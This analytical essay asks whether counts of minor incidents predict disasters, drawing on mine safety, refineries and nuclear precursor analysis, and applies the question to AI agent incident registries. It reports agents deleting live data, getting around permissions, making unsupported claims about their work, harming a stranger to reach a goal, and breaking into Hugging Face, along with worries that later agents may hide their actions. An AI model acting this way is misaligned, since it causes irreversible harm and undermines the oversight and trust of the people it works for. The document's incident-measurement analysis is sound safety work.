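Heinrich also blamed 88% of accidents on unsafe acts by workers. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Fred Manuele, a critic of Heinrich, thinks this figure did more harm than any of Heinrich's others because it led companies to correct workers and neglect the system they worked in. Doing the same in the PocketOS case would mean blaming the agent and leaving its access token able to delete live data.

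### Two claims that people confuse

People use the triangle to support two different claims. One is that workplaces with more small accidents also have more large ones. The other is that preventing small accidents prevents large ones.

A factory with 1,000 workers will probably have more cut fingers and more deaths than a factory with 100, so the two counts rise together. If the larger factory gives everyone gloves, fewer workers will cut their fingers, but a crane will be just as likely to collapse.

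The correlation between small and large accidents is enough for small ones to serve as a warning. Reducing small accidents to prevent disasters works only if the causal claim is also true. Manuele rejects that claim, according to Yorio and Moore, and argues that deaths and severe injuries often happen without any warning from lesser accidents. Rewarding managers for low accident counts can even destroy the correlation, since workers may then stop reporting minor injuries while the danger stays the same.

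### Injuries and deaths in American mines

The largest test described here supports the correlation. American mines must report injuries and certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as unplanned roof falls, fires and explosions. Yorio and Moore used records from 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to compare each mine's reports in one year with whether it had a fatal accident in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one fatal accident in a year.

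The table gives the average for mines in the year before a fatal accident, as a multiple of the average for other mines. The figure in the first row is rough because it is calculated from very small averages.

| Type of incident | Number per mine | Number per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 9 times | 1.7 times |
| Injury with lost or restricted working days | 10 times | 2.1 times |
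| Other reportable injury | 10 times | 1.7 times |
| Reportable event without injury | 15 times | 6.7 times |

Much of the difference in the first column comes from the size of the mines. People at a larger mine work more hours in total, so both minor injuries and deaths are more likely there.

Yorio and Moore then estimated the effect of each type of incident on the odds of a fatal accident the next year, holding hours worked and the other types constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each additional permanently disabling injury was associated with 37% higher odds, and each additional event without injury with 2% higher odds. Injuries of intermediate severity had no detectable effect. Doubling the hours worked was associated with about 70% higher odds, so a mine's size was more informative than any single incident.

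These results don't support a fixed ratio. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 events without injury would match the effect of one permanently disabling injury. But odds multiply with each further event, so their unadjusted figures imply about 25 events, and their adjusted figures about 16.

The pattern also depends on how researchers define severity. When Yorio and Moore grouped mines by the total working days lost to injury, the results looked more like Heinrich's triangle. After they adjusted for hours worked, they found that mines that lost more than 100 days had 2.7 times the odds of a fatal accident the next year, compared with mines that lost none. Mines that lost 17 to 100 days had 1.75 times the odds, and mines that lost 1 to 16 days were no different from those that lost none.

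Events without injury predicted deaths when many injuries did not, perhaps because these events were often more dangerous. About three-quarters of them were falls of rock from the roof or from the face (the wall that miners are cutting), which can easily kill anyone standing underneath. A worker who strains his back, by contrast, has usually not come close to dying. Yorio and Moore suggest that the no-injury events may have shared causes with deaths, but they did not test this.

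They conclude that a mine that reduces minor incidents should have fewer deaths, though they don't know how many fewer. Their data can't establish this, because poor management could cause both minor incidents and deaths. If so, a mine that dealt with the incidents one by one might have as many deaths as before. A proper test would change how some mines deal with minor incidents and compare their deaths with those at other mines. Only about 50 mines a year had a fatal accident, so the test would need to include a very large number of mines or run for many years.

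*Heinrich Revisited* also found that less severe incidents can predict deaths at a mine the following year. Yorio and Moore were two of its researchers, and the data came from the same regulator, so it is not independent confirmation.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and ignited. The CSB, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to set up an independent inquiry. BP formed and paid for an 11-member panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State.

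The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, distinguished personal safety, which concerns injuries such as those from slips and falls, from process safety, which concerns the leaks, fires and explosions that can happen when equipment or procedures fail to contain dangerous materials. CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* quotes a statement in which the panel credited BP with significant improvements in personal injury rates before the explosion.

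In a passage of the report that Izundu quotes, the panel wrote that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance".

Texas City is the strongest counterexample to using minor injuries to predict disasters, because BP's injury count was falling before the explosion. But one explosion can't refute a correlation, since even a well-run refinery can have a terrible accident. The panel's review is better evidence because it found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's US refineries, including the four besides Texas City. The panel members knew about the explosion, though, and outcome bias may have made them harsher.

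The BP case is evidence against using slips and falls to judge the danger of an explosion, but not against using small leaks or failed alarms. The CSB called for a better system for reporting incidents and for new indicators of safety performance, rather than asking BP to stop counting.

### Small events on the way to a large one

The difference between a slip and a leak is that only the leak is a step towards an explosion. A causal pathway is a chain of events that leads from a first fault to a particular kind of harm. For each pathway,

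serious accidents = small events × share of small events that become serious

That share can vary greatly between pathways. Suppose a refinery has 1,000 slips and falls and 10 chemical leaks a year. One in 1,000 slips and falls kills somebody, and one in 100 leaks causes an explosion that kills 15 people. The next year, a safety campaign halves the falls, but the pipes corrode and the leaks double.

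| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and falls | 1,000 | 500 |
| Chemical leaks | 10 | 20 |
| All small events | 1,010 | 520 |
| Expected deaths from falls | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Expected deaths from explosions | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| All expected deaths | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The total number of small events falls by almost half, while expected deaths rise by 40%. A manager who counted the leaks separately would see the danger growing.

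Small events predict disasters better within one pathway because both start with the same steps. Corroded pipes cause more leaks, and more leaks give more chances of an explosion. But even here, the prediction fails if small events become more or less likely to turn serious. If the refinery switched off its gas alarms, explosions would become more likely without any increase in leaks.

By the same reasoning, reducing small events also prevents large ones when it removes a cause they share. Replacing the corroded pipes would prevent both leaks and explosions. Giving workers masks would prevent injuries from the fumes but not explosions.

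Research on the causes of accidents broadly fits this explanation. Bellamy concluded in a 2015 study that analysing smaller occupational accidents can help to prevent major ones if both involve the same type of hazard. This contradicts the view that personal and process safety are unrelated, but it also rules out treating all minor accidents alike.

A type of hazard can be narrow. *Which management system failures are responsible for occupational accidents* (2010) describes a Dutch project that analysed around 9,000 investigated accidents and produced 36 models, an average of 250 accidents per model. Narrow categories make comparisons between small and large accidents fairer, but they leave fewer accidents to compare.

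Studies comparing accidents of different severity have reached conflicting results. *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* (Salminen, Saari and colleagues, 1992) examined 99 serious accidents, 20 of them fatal. The fatal accidents differed from the others in type and in contributing factors. The sample of fatal accidents is small, and the study compared them only with other serious accidents, so it doesn't show how they differ from accidents that cause trivial injuries. Yorio and Moore cite a 2004 study of British railways that did find consistent causes across accidents of different severity.

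Some of the conflict may come from differences between industries. Winge and Albrechtsen (2018) found that the mix of accident types in construction varied with severity. They attribute this to differences in the work, the hazard, and the type and amount of energy involved. A dropped hammer and a dropped steel beam may have the same cause, but the hammer is far more likely to leave only a bruise.

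*Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents* (2001) takes a position between Heinrich and his critics. It argues that studying minor accidents can help companies prevent major ones only to a limited extent, and that overlooking this limit can seriously misdirect safety work, a warning that fits what happened at Texas City.

### How nuclear regulators measure closeness to disaster

Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for regulators to estimate the danger by counting them, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates how close each reported event came to damaging a reactor's core. A review committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant.

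NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. In outline, it works like this:

1. Reviewers check the event reports that plants must file against a list of criteria, and discard about 85% of them.
2. For an event that remains, analysts take a risk model of that particular plant. The model contains the sequences of failures that would end in core damage.
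3. They mark as failed whatever really failed in the event.
4. They give every other safeguard its usual chance of failing, even if it worked on the day.
5. They calculate the chance that enough of those safeguards would also have failed to damage the core.

The NRC calls the event a precursor if the result is at least 1 in 1,000,000, although the threshold is higher for some reactor shutdowns. If the result is at least 1 in 1,000, the NRC calls the event a "significant precursor" and includes it in its reports to Congress.

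A simplified example with invented numbers shows why it matters to hold the failures fixed. A plant loses its outside power supply. It has two backup generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the staff have a 1 in 100 chance of not restoring power in time. If these failures are independent, the chance of core damage is 1 in 1,000,000. If one generator actually failed that day, the analyst sets its chance of failure to 1, and the chance of core damage rises to 1 in 10,000. The core was unharmed in both cases, so the two events would look the same in a count of damaged cores.

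The NRC uses a second calculation when equipment is broken but has not yet been needed. If the same generator is out of order for several weeks, and the plant has a 2% chance of losing outside power in that time, the fault adds about 2 in 1,000,000 to the chance of core damage. A fault that lasts twice as long adds about twice as much risk.

Multiplying the two generators' chances of failure would give too low a figure if one cause, such as contaminated fuel, could disable both. The NRC's models allow for such common causes, but they cannot include a combination of failures that nobody has thought of.

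On 24 July 2024, Unit 1 of the South Texas Project lost its outside power. The reactor shut down automatically, and emergency generators and backup feedwater pumps started. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the chance of core damage, given these events, at 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 250,000. That was high enough to classify the event as a precursor, but a significant precursor requires a chance at least 250 times as high.

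The number of precursors is a much poorer measure of danger than their probabilities. The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72.

The threshold can also distort the count. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 had a result of 6 in 1,000,000, higher than the South Texas event's, but the NRC did not class it as a precursor. Waterford's threshold for such shutdowns was 18 in 1,000,000, because the NRC raises the threshold to match the risk from certain losses of cooling at each plant.

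The NRC found no increase in the rate of precursors over the decade, and takes this as a sign that its oversight and the plants' risk management remain effective. The NRC is judging its own oversight here, and its conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Two events dominate the risk, so the danger could change considerably without a clear trend in the number of precursors.

### When small events have been informative

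Small events have been most informative when people counted the kinds that could lead to the disaster they feared. The NRC counted 74 precursors over the decade, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. But 16 precursors in the last three years involved failures of emergency diesel generators, matching the highest three-year count on record. Plants need these generators when they lose outside power, and both of the decade's most dangerous precursors began with such a loss. The high number of generator failures could be an early warning that the low total obscures, but it could also be chance, since the NRC found no statistically significant trend in these failures over the decade.

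The events must also be reported under a consistent rule. Heinrich's triangle has ten times as many accidents without injury as with injury, but Yorio and Moore's records contain about 149,000 injuries and only 22,140 events without injury. The law requires mines to report only certain kinds of injury-free events, so the records leave out most of the events at the bottom of the triangle.

Nuclear records are equally odd, with more events in a higher-risk range than in a lower one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives totals for 1969 to 2005 which imply that 140 events had a chance of core damage between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and only 25 had a chance between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000. Reviewers may have discarded many of the milder events before anyone calculated their risk. The NRC has changed its screening criteria since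 1988, and such a change could be mistaken for a change in danger.

Finally, the small events must be frequent enough to show a pattern before the system changes. In the mines, one year's incidents helped to predict the next year's deaths. When Yorio and Moore tried intervals shorter than a year, so many periods had no incidents or deaths that they could not detect an effect for any type of incident. A mine may operate in much the same way for years, but users might replace an AI agent before they have a year of incidents to learn from.

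## Whether a rising count of software incidents is a warning

Several counts of AI incidents rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. If agents are becoming more dangerous, the rise could be an early sign of irreversible losses. But reports would also rise if agents stayed the same and more people used them, or if users became more likely to complain.

### What the Agent Incident Registry contains

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. It keeps a record only if a quote from a source supports it, and it merges reports of the same event. In 336 records, a system built on generative AI took the action itself, and in 81 of these (24%) somebody suffered real harm.

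The full set of records shows that the 24% figure depends mostly on how the events became public, so it doesn't measure how often agents cause harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

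Researchers usually report a weakness before anyone is harmed by it. If they published twice as many findings next year, the share of records with real harm would fall even if agents behaved as before. A few prolific publishers can also shift this share. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Without that site the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%.

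Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to infer failure rates or trends from the registry. They also don't know how many agents were running or how many actions those agents took, so they can't calculate a rate. Their employer sells security products for agents and could profit from an alarming trend, which makes their restraint more credible.

In the registry, real harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents but 8% of those about assistants, the least independent type. This difference is easy to misread because most of the assistant records are researchers' findings. Among failures without an attacker, real harm occurred in all 4 records about assistants and 13 of the 16 about fully autonomous agents.

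### Failures without an attacker

The Replit deletion is one of the failures that involved no attacker. Others include agents publishing posts without being told to and making errors in controlling machines. The following breakdown is inferred from Kumar and colleagues' figures.

| Type of failure | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| A generative agent acted | 38 | 34 |
| A physical machine without generative AI acted | 44 | 43 |
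| Other, such as a person acting on wrong AI output | 10 | 10 |

A slightly higher share of the records on physical machines involve harm, but this may only reflect what people report. Programmers may well post about an agent that nearly deleted a project, whereas a machine that nearly hits someone may never make the news. The registry also can't show whether physical failures cause more lasting losses. Its sources so rarely mentioned whether anyone could undo the damage that Kumar and colleagues left reversibility out of their analysis.

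The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Every case in InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, involves an attacker. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would never test for a failure like the Replit agent's, which involved no attacker.

### Counts that claim a rise

Other researchers claim a trend. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites yearly totals from the AI Index, a report by Stanford University. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects posts on X about AI systems that defied their users. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the Observatory's latest monthly figures. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), by three of the Centre's researchers, uses the same kind of evidence for an earlier period. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines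 news reports, lawsuits and companies' disclosures into one index.

| Count | Rise | Adjusted for growing use | Adjusted for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | From 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025 | No | No |
| Loss of Control Observatory | From 158 in June 2026 to 306 in July | No | No |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 4.9-fold in monthly incidents, October 2025 to March 2026 | No | Partly |
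| *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025 | Yes | No |

The AI Index provides little evidence about agents. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, and deepfakes accounted for 179 of the 346 cases that TechRound reports for 2025. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries, shows that the share involving fraud and misinformation has grown since 2022. The share it attributes to a lack of capability or robustness, which would probably include accidental deletions, has fallen every year since 2021. The database has kept growing in 2026. Atherton (2026) reports 108 new entries for the three months to January in *AI Incident Roundup*, and 148 for May to July.

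*The Watchtower Imperative* argues that incident totals are severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents. That may be true, but underreporting wouldn't explain the rise unless companies had become more open. The paper takes the rise as a sign that deployment is outpacing efforts to assure safety, but wider deployment alone could produce the same rise.

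The number of cases the Observatory recorded doubled in one month, but the increase is hard to interpret. Most of this year's cases came from software developers who posted about their own work, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports the Observatory's caution that its figures depend on how many people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems. The share of cases with more serious consequences also rose. Growth in use alone wouldn't explain that, though people may have become more willing to post about serious cases.

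Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for growing attention to scheming, meaning an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its users don't share, by counting posts that discussed it. Those posts increased 1.7-fold while incidents increased 4.9-fold, so the ratio of incidents to posts rose about 2.9-fold. But the number of people running agents may have grown faster than the number of posts. Bordoloi objects that the report relies on its language instead of its data. The complaint is fair about the word "scheming", because the researchers also counted single actions that went against a user's wishes but involved no concealment. Those cases are still relevant to whether agents obey instructions.

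Only *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares incidents with use. It finds that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, while its index of use grew 19-fold. The rate still falls when any single data source is removed. However, the incidents include accounts that companies banned and content that they removed, while the measure of use consists largely of people chatting with ChatGPT and Gemini. In the only comparison within one company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold in a year while messages grew 5.8-fold, so the rate per message fell by only about 12%. None of these figures measures damage per agent action. The researchers also think that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, so losses could grow while the incident rate falls.

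### How reports can triple while agents become safer

The number of reports depends on three things:

reported incidents = actions × rate of destructive actions × share reported

In this invented example, all three change at once.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100 million | 400 million |
| Destructive actions per million | 10 | 5 |
| Destructive actions | 1,000 | 2,000 |
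| Share reported | 10% | 15% |
| Reported incidents | 100 | 300 |

Suppose reports of incidents triple while agents take four times as many actions, each half as likely to be destructive. A company deciding whether to trust an agent with invoices needs the rate of destructive actions, which has halved, while a regulator worried about total damage needs their number, which has doubled. Neither can get the figure it needs from the number of reports alone.

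The rate of incidents per action can also mislead if it includes harmless actions such as reading files. Stein found that tools that change something account for a growing share of agents' tool use, so the rate could rise without agents becoming more careless.

### Repaired damage recorded as permanent

Databases can also be wrong about what happened after an incident. The OECD entry on Replit wrongly reports permanent data loss, and its AI-generated text cites that loss as a reason for classifying the event as an incident. Kumar and colleagues also write that the event caused "real data loss".

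An analyst who used this entry and the OECD's similar one on PocketOS to estimate the share of incidents in which data was recovered would get 0, although both customers recovered their data. This bias makes software look more dangerous than it is, whereas people fear that rollback makes it look less dangerous. It doesn't affect a count of destructive actions, because the agents deleted the data in both cases.

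### Five requirements for a leading indicator

A count of software incidents would be a valid leading indicator of worse losses elsewhere if it met five requirements:

1. People count the same kind of event in the same way over time.
2. They know how many occasions there were for such an event.
3. The events share a cause with the losses that people fear.
4. The count changes early enough for people to act on it.
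5. Earlier counts have predicted later losses.

Public counts do badly on the first. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, while the Observatory has 1,664 cases from 2026 alone. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, and the OECD's monitor starts from clusters of news articles. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how both have difficulty turning a complicated news story into a clean count. The OECD's monitor logged the news of the Observatory's July figures, which covered more than 300 incidents, as one incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

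Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database keeps updating its counts for past years. This may be why one total for 2025 is 346 and another is 362.

The public has no good denominator either, but companies do. Anthropic could count tool calls in its own traffic, and platforms such as Replit presumably know how many commands their agents run. If they published the rate of destructive actions per million changes, using the same definition each quarter, they would largely meet the first two requirements.

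The strongest reason to treat software incidents as a warning is that agents doing other work may fail from the same causes. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so an agent that pays invoices may well run on the same model as one that edits code. Many of the 547 failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed had little to do with programming. Agents ran destructive commands in 134 cases, got around permissions in 100, lost track of earlier instructions or the state of the work in 89, and made unsupported claims about their work in 86. An agent with access to a bank account could do all of these. Only 10 cases involved calls to functions that did not exist, a mistake specific to programming.

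Guessing instead of checking is probably the fault that carries over most easily from software to other work. The PocketOS agent apparently guessed what its deletion would affect, and the agent that ran up a $2,400 cloud bill never checked how much data there was or what the database would cost. An agent that paid an invoice without checking the account number would make the same kind of mistake.

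The Observatory also includes a case from outside software. A gym member in Australia used the agent OpenClaw, which apparently removed another member from the waiting list for a popular class to get its user a place. Eastern Eye reports that the agent later apologized but could not restore the other member's position. The harm was trivial, but the agent inflicted it on a stranger in pursuit of its goal and could not undo it.

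How early a warning comes depends on the source of the incident reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average delay of 170 days between an incident with a driverless car and its report in the AI Incident Database. A developer could replace an agent's model in that time. Posts on X can appear within minutes, but they are harder to verify. Kinds of failure may outlast individual models, however, since Tang and colleagues found agents violating explicit instructions throughout 20 months of logs. The warning is also useful only if agents make their mistakes in software before they handle much money, and Stein's figures show financial tools growing fast.

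Nobody appears to have tested whether agents' software incidents predict later losses elsewhere. Abraham and colleagues ran the closest test, using driverless cars in California, where companies must report every collision. They compared those reports with the AI Incident Database month by month and found a correlation of only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays of up to six months did not strengthen the correlation much.

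Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into a phase, such as "rare" or "rapid expansion", once from each source. The two classifications matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. If the database can't track past collisions, it is unlikely to predict future ones. The researchers add that incidents per mile fell while the raw count stayed flat, but the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

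A proper test for agents could follow the design of Yorio and Moore's study of mines. Researchers would compare each company's rate of destructive actions in software in one quarter with its wrong payments in the next. This would require records of wrong payments from many companies, which no public source has.

### Scoring the PocketOS deletion

A simple count gives every deletion the same weight, however close it came to disaster. The NRC's precursor method avoids this by calculating the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. All the probabilities in the following application to PocketOS are invented, because nobody has the data to estimate them.

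Suppose the outcome to avoid is the permanent loss of most of the data or money, and the agent makes the same wrong guess with the same access to a command that takes effect at once. In the real event, recovery then required the host to have a usable copy and its staff to restore it in time. If the first fails 10% of the time and the second 20%, recovery succeeds with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, so the chance of a permanent loss is 0.28.

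Without that copy, PocketOS would have had to rebuild its recent data from payment records, calendars and emails. Suppose this fails 90% of the time.

Now suppose the same guess sends a bank transfer to the wrong account. A spending limit might block the transfer, or the bank might recover the money. The loss is permanent only if both fail. If the limit misses the transfer half the time and recovery fails 70% of the time, the chance of a permanent loss is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35.

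| The same wrong guess | What could still prevent a permanent loss | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a volume that has a separate backup | A usable copy and a timely restore | 0.28 |
| Deletes a volume that has none | Rebuilding from other records | 0.90 |
| Sends a bank transfer | A spending limit or recovery by the bank | 0.35 |

PocketOS got its data back, so a count of permanent data losses would leave this event out, even though on these numbers it had more than a one in four chance of ending badly. The wrong payment is only slightly more dangerous than the deletion with a backup, and much less dangerous than the deletion without one. If the account had no spending limit, the payment's score would double to 0.70.

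The ranking of the PocketOS deletion and the bank transfer depends heavily on how often the host's copy is usable. If the copy were unusable half the time, the deletion would score 0.60, well above the transfer. That assumption isn't absurd, since Railway told another customer that a deleted volume could not be recovered.

The scores also cover only cases where the agent has already guessed. If agents guessed half as often when making payments as when working on software, there would be 50 wrong guesses in payments for every 100 in software. Those 50 would cause about 18 permanent losses instead of 35.

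A registry could add up such scores instead of counting incidents. Twenty deletions that each scored 0.01 would then contribute 0.2, less than the PocketOS deletion alone. But the registry's keepers would have to know which safeguards had worked, and Kumar and colleagues found no information about this in the sources for 390 of their 487 records.

### Whether small incidents prompt action

An incident could be useful as a "warning shot", which alarms people enough to make them prevent a worse one, even if counting incidents predicted nothing. Researchers disagree about how much people can rely on such warnings.

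Some incidents have changed what companies do. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the Replit incident forced the company to update its agent, and Railway extended its deletion delay after the PocketOS case. After an Uber driverless car killed someone in 2018, Uber suspended all its driverless operations and several states opened investigations, according to Abraham and colleagues. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 藺 reports in *報告指AI失控個案創紀錄 英監察組織促政府立法強制通報及干預* that OpenAI then paused part of its work on new models.

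Deepfakes are the counterexample. Abraham and colleagues estimate that reported incidents, adjusted for attention and the availability of tools, jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data. They think deepfakes differ from driverless cars because a regulator can contact the few companies that run the cars, while nobody can recall software that anonymous users have already copied. Incidents were fewer than expected after an early policy change at TikTok, but not after later measures such as the EU's AI Act.

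Agents are somewhere between the two. A few companies supply most of the models and can change them for everyone. But thousands of businesses decide what their own agents may do, and a warning to one may not reach the rest. The PocketOS deletion, for example, happened nine months after Replit's, and Replit's separation of test and live data did nothing to prevent it. Other companies may have learned from Replit, but nobody would hear about the deletions they prevented.

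The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Globaia's *Real-world incident record*, is not sure that people will get "such a clear warning shot" again before it is too late, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack made little effort to hide and a later group might hide what it did.

When damage is accidental, the warning is more likely to be lost because someone repairs the damage and never reports it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants the law to make companies monitor and report serious losses of control, and to let governments temporarily restrict an AI service. The reporting duty would capture more near misses if it depended on what the agent did. If it covered only permanent data loss, neither Replit nor PocketOS would have had to report anything.
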